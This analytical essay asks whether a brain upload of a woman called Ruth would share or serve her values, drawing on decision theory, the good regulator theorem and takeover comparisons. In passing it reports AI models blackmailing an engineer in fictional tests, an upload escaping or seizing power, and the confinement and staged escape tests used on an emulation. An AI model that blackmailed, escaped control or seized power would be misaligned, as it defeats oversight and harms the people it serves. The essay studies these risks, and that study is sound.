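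Suppose a learned component made the upload's attachment to Ruth's daughter weaken by 0.1% an hour. In a ten-minute test the attachment would fall by less than 0.02%, which nobody would detect. After 30 days, or 720 hours, the fraction left would be

0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.49.

An upload that ran a thousand times faster than Ruth would lose half of its attachment in about 43 minutes. Its memory and reasoning could stay perfect, so it might be able to explain the change.

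Longer tests would help, but the engineers would have nothing to compare the results with. Ruth's feelings change over a month too, and once the engineers have sliced her brain, no one can find out how her feelings would have changed. Her family might notice that something was wrong, but they might put it down to the shock of being uploaded.

### How much of the detail matters

Andregg reasonably replies that the wiring evidently contains a great deal of what a brain needs. Shiu's model leaves out neuromodulation, starts with every neuron silent and treats the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin as simply exciting the neurons they connect to. It has only one adjustable number, yet 91% of its predictions were right. Byrnes himself accepts the usual view that people learn mainly through changes at and around their synapses, which a good enough scan could capture.

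Everyday life also gives some reason to think that values are robust. Ruth drinks coffee, catches colds and once a year drinks too much wine. Each of these alters her brain chemistry, yet she still loves her daughter afterwards, which suggests that her lasting values don't depend on exact chemical levels. But her brain returns to its normal state each time, and an upload would need the mechanisms that bring it back.

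The fly results are weaker evidence about values than about reflexes. Flies extend their mouthparts towards sugar without having to learn to, and their wiring for it is much the same from one fly to the next, whereas Ruth learned to love her house. A participant in the discussion of davidad's plan mentions testing whether an uploaded worm remembers the foraging patterns that the original had learned. A clear success would be better evidence about values than a copy's ability to walk.

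### Would the copy want anything?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that even a good emulation would have desires. In *Everything and More* he replies to optimists such as Anders Sandberg, who in 2014 gave a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064. Mandelbaum's first objection is that a connectome omits neuromodulators and hormones. In the worm, these chemicals can affect every neuron and synapse, sometimes silencing a whole circuit. In people, serotonin drugs change moods, and testosterone levels predict aggression. An energetic woman's connectome might therefore produce a listless upload. This is an argument against copying the wiring alone, and davidad and Zanichelli's group would agree with it.

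His second objection would apply even to an emulation that included the brain's chemistry. According to two leading theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because of the role it plays, either as the object of another thought or as something available to reasoning, speech and action. A computer could reproduce either role. According to a third, biological theory, consciousness depends on the physical machinery of brains, including the way they convert between electrical and chemical signals, so a computer that only modelled this machinery would feel nothing.

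Mandelbaum explains one argument for the biological theory with an experiment. People glimpse three rows of four letters and can report only three or four of the twelve. But if a cue afterwards indicates any one row, they can report three or four letters from that row. Supporters infer that people consciously see all the letters, including those they can't report. Others dispute that interpretation, and Mandelbaum claims only that the theory remains a live possibility.

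If it is true, Mandelbaum argues, uploads may have no desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires they might not have beliefs either, because a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. An upload would then be a "giant calculator" that nobody knew how to motivate. Functionalists could answer that something smaller than the neuron does the relevant jobs, perhaps molecules, but he points out that engineers would then have to copy far more than they had hoped.

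He finds the objection that minds need bodies less convincing, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably give it a body and a world to act in. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that if a mind depends on its body and surroundings, a copy should reproduce the whole system rather than an isolated brain.

The conclusion that uploads would do nothing doesn't follow from the biological theory. Suppose an emulation reproduces every process that leads from the sound of Ruth's daughter crying to Ruth getting up. The upload will get up too, whether or not it feels anything. Mandelbaum accepts that a machine can act without wanting to if its designers have given it a goal, and in an upload the copied brain would supply the goal. His argument is more damaging to the claim that the upload would love the girl. The upload could have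 a state that guided everything it did as love would, which is all that fit in motive requires, but Ruth might not accept that as sharing her values.

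## Would an upload stay loyal to its original, and could anything else be?

Suppose engineers scan Ruth's brain without killing her and start an upload that has all her memories and reacts to everything exactly as she would. Ruth goes home, and the upload wakes up in a computer.

The advocate of uploading who proposed training an imitation on brain recordings has also made four claims about what such a copy could do for its original, and whether anything else could do as well:

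- **Weak upload sufficiency.** A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- **Strong upload sufficiency.** Near-perfect alignment between an original and her emulation is possible. It can even centre on the original, so that the emulation acts on the desires she had before the upload and gives its own well-being no special weight.
- **Weak upload necessity.** For a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless an emulation of her is at its core, explicitly or implicitly.
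- **Strong upload necessity.** It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

*Uploadism* is the view that uploads are both sufficient and necessary, so it is only as strong as the weaker of those two claims. The advocate is confident of weak sufficiency but thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people and not others. The advocate also thinks strong necessity has a decent chance of being true of nearly everyone.

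A perfect copy begins with sharing fit, whereas strong sufficiency, when it centres on the original, requires serving fit.

### Would Ruth turn on herself?

The evidence that an upload would stay loyal to its original is mostly introspective. The advocate reports caring roughly equally about future versions of themselves, whatever they are made of, and expects to feel sentimental about the original after becoming an upload. The advocate thinks an upload that gained power over everyone else would protect its original and try to improve her life, provided it had a comfortable environment and secure hardware. But the advocate admits that an upload forced to work constantly for nothing might try to escape and take back the life it remembers, and that torture could turn almost any upload against its original.

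Introspection has some value here, because a perfect copy would do whatever Ruth would do in its position. But Ruth has never been in that position, and she imagines it while she still has her house. The essayist Usul imagined the same situation and expected his copy to feel entitled to his possessions. Either people differ a great deal in how they would treat their originals, or at least one of these two is wrong about how they would act.

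### One house and two claimants

Before the scan, Ruth wants to live in her house, and that wish doesn't favour either the woman who will go home or the upload. Afterwards, both people have that wish, but only one of them can fulfil it.

How they settle the matter depends on how much each cares about the other. Suppose living in the house is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and each of them counts a benefit to the other as *w* times a benefit to herself. If the upload lets Ruth keep the house, the upload values that outcome at 10*w*. If they go to court, each has an even chance of winning and loses 3 in costs and misery, so each can expect 2. The upload values the lawsuit at 2 + 2*w*. It gives way only if

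10*w* > 2 + 2*w*,

which means that *w* has to be above a quarter.

An upload with a *w* of 0.1 cares a little about its original, as weak sufficiency requires, but still sues her. With a *w* of 1, which is close to what the advocate reports, it would rather give way than sue, but it doesn't mind which of them gets the house. Only an upload that gave Ruth's benefit more weight than its own would prefer her to have it. Since Ruth has the same *w*, each would rather give up the house than go to court if *w* is above a quarter, and neither would if it is below that.

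Ruth could reduce the conflict by deciding before the scan how to divide her property. At that point she has a reason to choose a fair division, such as the house for the original and the savings for the upload, and the upload would remember agreeing to it. Whether it kept the agreement would depend on how well Ruth keeps promises that have become inconvenient. The engineers could also give the upload an exact virtual replica of the house. That might satisfy its love of the kitchen and the garden, but not its feeling that it paid for the real one. They couldn't replicate her daughter without uploading the girl too.

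Engineers could also edit the upload. The advocate thinks that strengthening traits such as sentimentality could bring its values closer to the original's, and that a few people are already sentimental enough that their uploads would act almost as the original's slave. But an edited upload is no longer a perfect copy, and its loyalty comes partly from the engineers, who would face some of the same difficulties they have with designed minds. It also might not be possible to replace every "I" in the upload's mind with "Ruth". The advocate argues that a mind has to think about itself to correct its mistakes, and that its values grow out of concepts that already refer to itself. If so, the "I" in Ruth's wish about the house is connected to much of the rest of her mind.

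### A thousand days in a day

If the upload runs a thousand times faster than Ruth, each of her days lasts about 2.7 years for it. When she says a five-second sentence, the upload waits 83 minutes for it to end. After a week of her time, the upload has 19 years of memories that she doesn't share, and her daughter is only a week older.

The advocate accepts that engineers could ruin an upload's loyalty by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane, but expects competent engineers to avoid this. They could run the upload at Ruth's speed, though it would then get no more done than she does. Or they could give it companions that ran equally fast, but then most of the people it cared about might soon be strangers to Ruth.

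As a rough model of how much speed matters, suppose a person's values move one unit in a random direction with each year of experience. Random steps partly cancel out, so after *n* years the typical distance from the starting point is √*n*. After one calendar year, Ruth and an upload running at her speed, with one year of experience each, would typically be √2, or about 1.4, units apart. Ruth and an upload running a thousand times faster would be √1001, or about 32, units apart. Adults' values are probably more stable than this, so both distances would be smaller. But an upload's circumstances might push its values steadily in one direction, and then the steps would not cancel.

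Its lack of a body is one such circumstance. In an online debate about uploading, a sceptic argued that people are mostly defined by their physical needs, so a mind that never got hungry or tired, or that had free simulated food, would not want what humans want and might stop being loyal to them. Another participant replied that a middle-class adult spends hours on meals without building her aims around them, and that paying for computer time instead of rent wouldn't change much. A third asked why engineers wouldn't just simulate whichever needs turned out to matter.

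An upload with simulated needs would keep Ruth's appetite, but that appetite would no longer conflict with its distress at slaughter. It could eat a virtual roast chicken every Thursday without harming any bird, so it would have no reason to keep telling itself that eating meat is a forgivable weakness. After some years, even a perfectly copied upload might see Ruth's weekly shopping as plain cruelty.

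The upload might also change itself on purpose. The advocate thinks it could safely write software tools whose workings it understood, much as Ruth can use a calculator without becoming a different person. Editing its own mind is riskier. It might decide that a dread of abattoirs served no purpose in a world without them, and reduce that dread slightly. An upload that objected to slaughter a little less would then choose the next edit.

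The advocate expects a single upload to drift from its original unless someone prevents it. The upload would have to keep studying Ruth to understand her current goals, and even then its loyalty would probably weaken over time. Very short runs would avoid most of this drift. An upload that ran for twenty seconds, for example, might warn Ruth that she was about to regret a line of thought. The engineers could also replace a longer-running upload with a fresh scan every morning, though an upload that knew about this might object.

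### Do people endorse their own changes?

Ruth's own values will change too, and few people would call that a betrayal. In a discussion of the four claims, a commenter said he had different values ten years ago, so a fast copy of him would soon diverge. The advocate replied that people usually endorse the way their values change.

The commenter was unconvinced. He guessed that about 70% of that endorsement was tautology, since people judge their present values by those same values, and another 20% came from a habit of justifying oneself afterwards. He guessed that only 10% was real agreement, meaning that the earlier self, if asked, would have preferred the later values. An upload's approval of its own development is therefore weak evidence that it is still loyal to Ruth. Ruth is the earlier self in this case, and she can still be asked whether she prefers the upload's values.

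The commenter also pointed out that at four or five, the advocate would have wanted to spend far more of their money on sweets and toys. The advocate answered that they had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, and that minds become much more stable in adulthood. The commenter agreed that adult minds are more stable, but thought that preferences still change over decades and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

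*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. Its studies covered more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. People may exaggerate their past changes, so faulty memory might explain part of the gap. Still, if Ruth sincerely says that she would never turn on her original, she is probably underestimating how much the upload will change.

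The advocate argues more modestly that it is hard to imagine hating your past self enough to want him killed. Most people probably feel some affection for who they were 15 years ago, which is decent evidence for weak sufficiency. But Ruth's past self can't ask for the house back, whereas a living original could make such demands of an upload. The commenter could also easily imagine hundreds of years of change turning him into someone he would find horrifying. An upload running a thousand times faster than Ruth would live through 300 years in less than four months.

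Weak sufficiency therefore seems plausible for an upload that people treat well and don't run much faster than its original. Strong sufficiency would need either an unusually devoted original or an edited copy, as well as a way to stop the upload's values from drifting.

### Does an AI have to become Ruth to follow her values?

The claims about necessity imply that an upload's loyalty may be the best available even if it is imperfect. The advocate believes that a person's values are about as complex as her mind, so working out exactly what she wants nearly amounts to running her mind. If so, an AI that learned Ruth's values by watching her would gradually become a copy of her. Each thing it learned would add detail to the model of her that it consulted before acting, until the model was complete. Until then, the AI would have to know that it was unfinished, to avoid harming her before it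 understood her.

This argument depends on the word "exactly". The advocate concedes that an AI serving Ruth might not need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses, or much else in her brain. Nobody has to simulate her to know that she would carry her daughter out of the fire first. A few difficult questions, such as what she would think about meat after a year's reflection, might require something close to a simulation, but that is a reason to simulate her occasionally, not to build the AI around her. The argument also assumes that no rules exist for turning Ruth's drives into preferences, which Wei Dai considers an open question.

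The advocate accepts that some people's values are simpler than their minds. A strict utilitarian who wants everyone's preferences satisfied could state most of her values in a paragraph. But even she usually cares a bit more about herself and her family, and if an AI had to describe those people in full, the description would be very long.

The weak claim is also hard to test, because it covers AIs built only "implicitly" around an emulation. A defender could say that any successful AI must contain a hidden emulation. The claim becomes testable if an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of Ruth's behaviour, as Zanichelli and colleagues require, because an AI that predicted her choices from a page of notes would then be a counterexample.

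Another commenter objected that any powerful AI whose goals involve Ruth will build an accurate model of her, whether it aims to help or swindle her. The advocate replied that building a model of someone is different from making it a core part of how one decides. That is right, but it means that proving loyal AIs must contain a model of Ruth would not be enough, since an AI that aimed to swindle her would contain one too.

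### The good regulator theorem

The advocate knows of no rigorous proof of necessity, but would like to see one in the style of the good regulator theorem. A *regulator* is anything that keeps outcomes steady while conditions vary. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat, which responds to random changes in the outside temperature.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible *entropy*,

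H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose that Ruth comes home hungry, tired or upset, and a kitchen robot serves chicken, soup or ice cream. The right dish leaves her content and the wrong one leaves her grumpy. If the robot is right 80% of the time, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If it is right 90% of the time, it is 0.47 bits, and if it is always right, zero.

The proof starts from a robot that sometimes serves soup and sometimes chicken when Ruth is tired, where the two dishes lead to different outcomes. The robot could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always serving the dish that leads to the more common one, because that would make the outcomes more uneven. The best possible robot therefore never lets the same state lead to two outcomes. If two dishes lead to the same outcome, alternating between them is needless complication, so the simplest of the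 best robots always serves the same dish for a given state. Its actions are then a function of Ruth's states, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

In this example the model of Ruth is a list of three moods and three dishes. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a robot that made Ruth grumpy every evening would get the best possible score, an entropy of zero.

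Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, and that a regulator which merely passed on whatever it received would count as a model. He then proves that a regulator must really hold a model if it meets four conditions:

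- It makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to store what it needs until later.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- Later information determines which task it faces, and the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter in at least one of them.

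Such a regulator stores the equivalent of its probabilities for each state of the system, given the early information. This is better support for necessity, because an AI that must be ready to serve Ruth in any situation, from dinner to a house fire, must keep everything it has learned about her that might matter. But the theorem only requires it to keep probabilities, in any encoding, and it can do that without containing a copy of her. If the AI only ever cooks dinner, it needs to keep only what matters for dinner.

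More recent versions of the theorem apply more widely because they use a weaker definition of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. An observer can describe a doorstop, their example, as always believing that things are as they should be. By the same definition, a garden fence that keeps Ruth's daughter off the road has a model of her.

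Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a regulator's model of the world as the information the two share, measured by how many bits shorter a description of the world becomes when the regulator is known. He states that this does not require a replica. If switching a regulator on makes the record of what happens Δ bits simpler, Ruffini shows that any particular explanation in which the world and the regulator share M bits has a probability of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If Δ is 20 and M is only 10, the bound is about a thousand times lower than if M were 20. So a regulator that makes a big difference probably carries information about what it regulates, but this is a weak requirement, since Ruth's supermarket receipts also carry information about her.

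### Handing over every decision

The advocate also mentioned an unpublished theorem by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein about when an agent's choices are aligned with a person's. They have since published a related result with three colleagues in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about when a person should let an AI decide for her if she is unsure what it believes and wants.

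They first consider a person who would hand over every possible decision. Let u be her utility function and v the AI's. Under some technical assumptions, she can rationally do this only if, for any two options *a* and *b*,

E[u(a) | AI] > E[u(b) | AI] implies E_AI[v(a)] > E_AI[v(b)].

The left side is her comparison of the options after learning everything about the AI's beliefs and values, and the right side is the AI's comparison. If the two disagreed in some case, someone could construct a decision whose options differed only in that case. The AI would then choose the option she ranks lower, and she would have done better to decide for herself.

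This result is close to what the advocate wanted, since an AI that Ruth could trust with everything would have to rank options almost exactly as she would if she knew what it knew. But it constrains only the AI's choices, so an AI could satisfy it whether or not it contained a copy of her. The theorem also assumes that both sides maximize expected utility, so strictly it applies to an idealized version of Ruth whose preferences are more consistent than her real ones.

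A particular task requires far less agreement. In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 to her on average, so without help she opens it. If she lets Bob decide instead, he can first rule out one of the two wrong amounts. Letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her if he shared her values. But half the time he gains 4 more than she does from opening the box, and half the time 3 less. Letting him decide is therefore worth only 1.92 to her, so she should decide for herself. If his incentives differed only slightly from hers, she should let him decide.

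An agent with better opportunities can be useful even if it is badly misaligned. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice might rationally delegate to someone who was trying to harm her, if the worst he could do was still better than the best she could do alone. The advocate allows a similar exception for an AI that is sealed in a computer and proves theorems for a user, with a separate program to check the proofs. The AI wouldn't need to know anything about the user, though the advocate doubts that anyone could make it safe for much beyond mathematics.

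### Altruists, parents and friends

People already care about each other without being copies of each other, and the advocate considers three cases that might refute strong necessity.

Altruists come closest. Two people who both want only to prevent as much suffering as possible might each be glad to see the other in charge, though neither is an emulation of the other. The advocate accepts this as a possible counterexample, but suspects that their ideal worlds would differ slightly, and that this would show once there were no emergencies left. Most altruists also care less about the people they help than those people care about themselves. Ruth, for example, shares an altruist's concern for chickens but would not want an altruist to decide who gets her house.

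The advocate thinks parents are not really aligned with their children. Parents teach their children their own values, and children want their parents' approval, so the two grow more alike. This is partly right, since Ruth's daughter would eat ice cream for every meal and Ruth doesn't let her. But Ruth is still more devoted to her daughter than an upload with a *w* of 0.1 would be to its original. She serves her daughter's interests rather than her wishes, which is one of the targets Gabriel lists for an AI. She does this without anything like an emulation of a small child in her head.

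Close friends are good at imagining each other's thoughts, which the advocate sees as support for uploadism. But affection may be the cause of this understanding rather than its result, since people pay attention to those they love and so come to know them well. A poker player may study an opponent just as closely in order to take his money. And a loyal friend may not understand half of what Ruth does but still drive her to hospital at three in the morning.

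None of these cases shows perfect agreement, so they don't refute strong necessity. They do count against weak necessity, because ordinary brains produce a good deal of loyalty using fairly crude models of other people. But nobody knows how to give a designed mind a parent's devotion, as Byrnes's unfinished work on social instincts shows.

### A pointer to Ruth

An AI could also have a *pointer* to Ruth, which would refer to her without describing her, as an address refers to a house without describing its rooms. The AI would aim at whatever Ruth wants and learn the details as it needed them, much like the robot that had to learn how its human felt about paperclips. The pointer would also remove most of the complexity that comes from self-reference. For example, to give Ruth's family extra weight, the AI would only have to know who they are.

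The AI would still need a partial model of Ruth, if only to know when to ask her. Suppose that serving her the wrong dinner is five times as bad as interrupting her. The AI should then ask whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, so it should guess if it is 90% sure that she wants chicken but ask if it is only 70% sure. Judging its own uncertainty accurately requires far less knowledge of Ruth than predicting everything she would say. But an AI that made ten thousand decisions a day could not ask her about most of them, and the faster it worked, the more it would have to rely on predicting her.

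The advocate agrees that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a model of her, but thinks it is very hard to build. Training might produce an AI that aimed to satisfy whoever was logged into Ruth's account, or to produce recordings of her voice saying yes. Even with a correct pointer, the AI would have a reason to make her easier to please, as Chalmers warned. If she died, it would have no one left to ask, and if she had been uploaded, it would have to decide which of the two was Ruth. A copy avoids these problems because it consults its own values, though those gradually stop being hers.

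The advocate also prefers a copy because the copy would be the one that became powerful. Someone who wants to spend ten thousand years proving theorems may get much of that from an upload that remembers being her. Dai asks about people with more indexical values, who want to be powerful themselves rather than have a powerful copy. An upload would not satisfy them either. He also asks about people at the other extreme, who would be content with any AI that brought about a good outcome for everyone. Ruth is somewhere in between. She might like an upload to go on caring about animals after her death, but she would be better off with an AI that didn't want her house for itself to look after it while she is away.

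## Would a fit with one person be good for others, and for the new mind?

Even if the engineers overcome all these difficulties and Ruth's upload wants exactly what she wants, her neighbours might not want it to become powerful. Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. Stalin had human desires, but Russia's citizens suffered under his rule. A burglar and a householder both want money and comfort, so the householder needs a lock. Dearnaley points out that people would never have bothered with locks or police if human values were enough to align them with one another.

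By Dearnaley's standard, a well-aligned agent would have no self-interested desires. Its only final goal would be whatever was best for the people it served, and it would want to survive only so that it could go on helping them. Even very good parents fall short of this. Such an agent would have serving fit with a whole population, whereas a copy of Ruth has sharing fit with one member of it.

Ordinary societies cope with selfishness because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, so courts and police can usually restrain people who need it. Uploads could escape this by running faster, copying themselves, merging their memories and improving their own minds. Dearnaley expects most uploads to lose the resulting race, along with everyone else, since an upload with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against one with an IQ of 10,000 and Stalin's morals. He doubts that a virtual palace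 would satisfy the winner, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and they rarely feel safe enough to retire.

He concludes that AI alignment must come before uploading and that uploading can't replace it. Only a well-aligned superintelligent legal system, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, could make everyone behave.

Dearnaley's distinction is sound, and it applies even to people far kinder than Stalin. Ruth would save her daughter before two strangers. If her upload controlled a city's supply of a scarce drug, the same preference could lead it to let strangers die. His conclusion about what must come first is less well supported, because it assumes that only an aligned superintelligence could keep uploads in check.

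### Letting uploads restrain one another

The advocate of uploading would start with more than ten people and eventually upload perhaps everyone. If some of them turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

This works only if the others can keep up. Suppose ten uploads start with equal computing power. Nine follow safety rules and double their power every two months, while the tenth ignores the rules and doubles its power every month. After *n* months the tenth has more than the other nine combined if

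2ⁿ > 9 × 2^(n/2),

which happens after about 6.3 months. The nine have to discover what it is doing and stop it before then.

Rules could remove some of these advantages. Dearnaley proposes that a person and all her copies should share one vote and one set of rights, so that nobody could win an election by copying herself. He would ban the more dangerous abilities or attach conditions to them, such as supervision by an aligned AI. A commenter suggests that people could switch troublemakers off or copy them less often, though whether they could depends on who controls the computers.

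A critic of the advocate's plan also worries about control of the computers, fearing that people will fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they like to them, undetected. Even if a government inspected the servers, the critic thinks the emulations' rights would erode in favour of those with more influence. In the critic's view, democracies remain stable partly because their citizens could overthrow the government, which emulations on a private server could not do.

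The advocate replies that nobody can predict a society of emulations in such detail, and that people will put enormous effort into planning once uploading looks practical. This doesn't really answer the objection, which requires only that some uploads be powerless and some owners cruel or indifferent. The advocate concedes elsewhere that humanity's record is poor, since laws against animal cruelty exist alongside factory farms. Ruth is similarly inconsistent, because she buys meat every Thursday but can't bear to watch slaughter.

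Even well-behaved uploads might lose to minds built without human limits. Another commenter imagines a company that employs only uploads, which would probably lose to a rival that designs new minds. The rival's minds could hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people, and could split into several personalities and recombine.

The advocate compares this to *gradual disempowerment*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. The advocate thinks regulators could ban the rival's designs, or uploads could learn to improve themselves while keeping their values almost unchanged. Either might work, but a ban would have to cover every country where the rival could set up, and nobody yet knows how to improve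 uploads this way.

### Is a decent person safer than an alien goal?

The best reply to Dearnaley may be that the alternative, an AI with an arbitrary goal, is worse. Such an AI might care about nothing that people value, while almost any human likes friendship and happiness. The advocate therefore considers an evil upload a much smaller risk than the one people already face from unaligned AI.

The commenter who imagined the two companies disagrees, and psychopaths are only one of his reasons. Some of his distant ancestors could already worship as they chose, but left to found communities where nobody was allowed to dissent. He thinks an AI perfectly aligned with those ancestors might bring about something worse than extinction.

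Wei Dai similarly fears that people would do terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, or would waste them. The advocate isn't much troubled by a loss of 10–20%, and doubts it would be that large, because most of the advocate's own wants have diminishing returns. An upload of Ruth could have everything she wants with a tiny part of one galaxy, so it would lose little by leaving the rest to others. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants every living person to obey him.

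Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) questions whether the human would be safer. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI models only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. But if an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values could be much stranger than any human's. Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. A participant in a discussion of the paper recalls that he and others had previously concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

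Forethought's argument relies partly on current models behaving well, but Kutasov's group reported that some of them would blackmail an engineer in fictional tests. Its argument about people who seize power also applies less to Ruth if others choose her and she never sought the role. A decent volunteer is probably safer than an AI with a random goal, but not clearly safer than one carefully trained to be good.

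### What power does to people

Even without the ordinary drift of a long-running upload, power might make a decent volunteer less decent. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of research, reports that power makes people feel entitled and can lead them to act unethically in their own interest. In brain-imaging experiments, power made people mind more when they received less than others and less when they received more.

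Other findings are mixed. *When those who know do share* describes experiments that counted how many important facts people shared. When the goal was simply to do the task, powerful participants in the first experiment shared 0.8 facts on average and those with little power shared 1.7. The gap was smaller in the next two experiments, and in the second it could have been due to chance. When participants had a group goal, power made no consistent difference. *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that, according to existing theories, power can increase or decrease moral behaviour.

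One explanation is that power amplifies tendencies people already have. *Out of Control!?* cites a study in which people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when they thought of themselves as individuals than when they thought of themselves as group members. *Cheating at the Top* finds that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does.

This gives some support to choosing candidates carefully, because it suggests that character matters at least as much as position. But the powerful people in such research were still accountable to someone, and none of them could copy themselves. If power amplifies existing traits, Ruth's upload might become more generous to animals and also more determined to put her daughter first.

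### Choosing whom to upload

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose criteria for choosing the first person to upload, drawing on how NASA chose astronauts and how the Human Genome Project chose donors. The candidate should be a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who is friendly, charitable, averse to conflict and happy with life. She should value everyone's welfare, honesty, achievement and independence, and care less about power or tradition. The criteria exclude the project's staff and their relatives, and anyone with a significant brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violent crime.

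Selection has three stages. Applicants fill in a form and write a short essay, then take a deliberately long and tedious set of personality tests. Finally, a small group lives with the researchers for as long as the project can afford. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that one of them going rogue would matter less.

Some of these criteria conflict with the purpose. People who dislike conflict may be pleasant company, but they would be bad at restraining the one upload that sought power. Feygin and colleagues favour achievement and independence because people with these values tend to feel satisfied with life, but that is little evidence that they will treat others well. Ruth might pass most of the tests without anyone learning what she would do to strangers for her daughter's sake.

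Dangerous people may also pass. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to screen the first uploads for narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others. They warn that the most dangerous people usually have no diagnosis or criminal record, because they control their impulses and know how to seem kind. Such people can lie on a questionnaire, and making it tedious would only weed out the impatient. The months of living together are a better test, though a charming manipulator could fool the researchers and the other candidates too. Althaus and Baumann hope that brain measurements will eventually be harder to fake, but these need much more research.

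Imperfect screening still helps. If one volunteer in a hundred is dangerous, a team of ten picked at random has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one. A test that caught nine in ten dangerous volunteers would reduce this to about 1%, and one that caught half would reduce it to about 5%. Althaus and Baumann add that even if none of the first uploads were malevolent, competition might favour malevolent ones later.

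The advocate would choose the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that they wouldn't make a mistaken idea about values permanent. Dai objects that many people would oppose this selection as unrepresentative. He thinks philosophical competence is correlated with atheism, for example, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented. Feygin and colleagues have the same problem with their criteria. They want candidates from many cultures, but they also prefer people who care little about tradition, which would exclude much of what makes those cultures different.

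Dai also asks why the first uploads, once they had power, would upload everyone else. The advocate promises to try to upload many like-minded people in the second batch and not to seize sole control. But only one candidate has made this promise, and the people left out would have no way to enforce it.

### Emma

The most direct way to protect everyone else is to change the upload. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests editing, monitoring and controlling an upload if humanity is in desperate danger and can't align AI any other way. Researchers could read and alter every part of an emulated brain, so they might make it safer than an artificial network they understood less well. The commenter calls this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it in that case.

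Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, examine what such a process could do to the new mind. They imagine a company in 2080 that combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into an emulation called Emma. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and after about another million she can think clearly.

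The company then puts her in virtual situations to see whether she will harm humans, often making her believe that she has escaped. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. When she has unwanted thoughts, they make her feel fear or anxiety until the thoughts stop. They also subject her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. She comes to hold the company's chosen values deeply, and they feel like her own. This stage takes ten million years of her time and just under two years of the company's. Copies of her undergo another ten billion years of tests before general release.

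Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. The last column below is an assessment of how far a faithful upload of Ruth would escape each one.

| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | Would Ruth's upload escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes | Only if her makers also cared about her for her own sake |
| Destruction | Deletes unsatisfactory copies | Only if the first attempt worked |
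| Suffering | Uses distress to train and test her | Largely, if nobody needed to correct her |
| Deception | Stages false escapes | Yes, if nobody tested her secretly |
| Brainwashing | Removes unwanted beliefs and goals | Yes, until someone edited her |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts | Not if others were afraid of her |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without fair pay | Depends on her owners |
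| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure laboratory | Not if others were afraid of her |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities | Not if others were afraid of her |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote or property | Depends on the law |

Engineers who shape a mind's values by trial and error will find it hard to avoid destruction, suffering, deception and brainwashing, so these wrongs are the most relevant to fitting one mind to another's values. If Ruth's upload had her values from the start, most of that shaping would be unnecessary. But the first attempt to upload her would probably fail, and the engineers might have to discard many confused or frightened versions of Ruth before one worked. Dearnaley's conditions for powerful uploads include losing mental privacy and accepting changes to their values, which would also bring back some of the wrongs that copying avoids.

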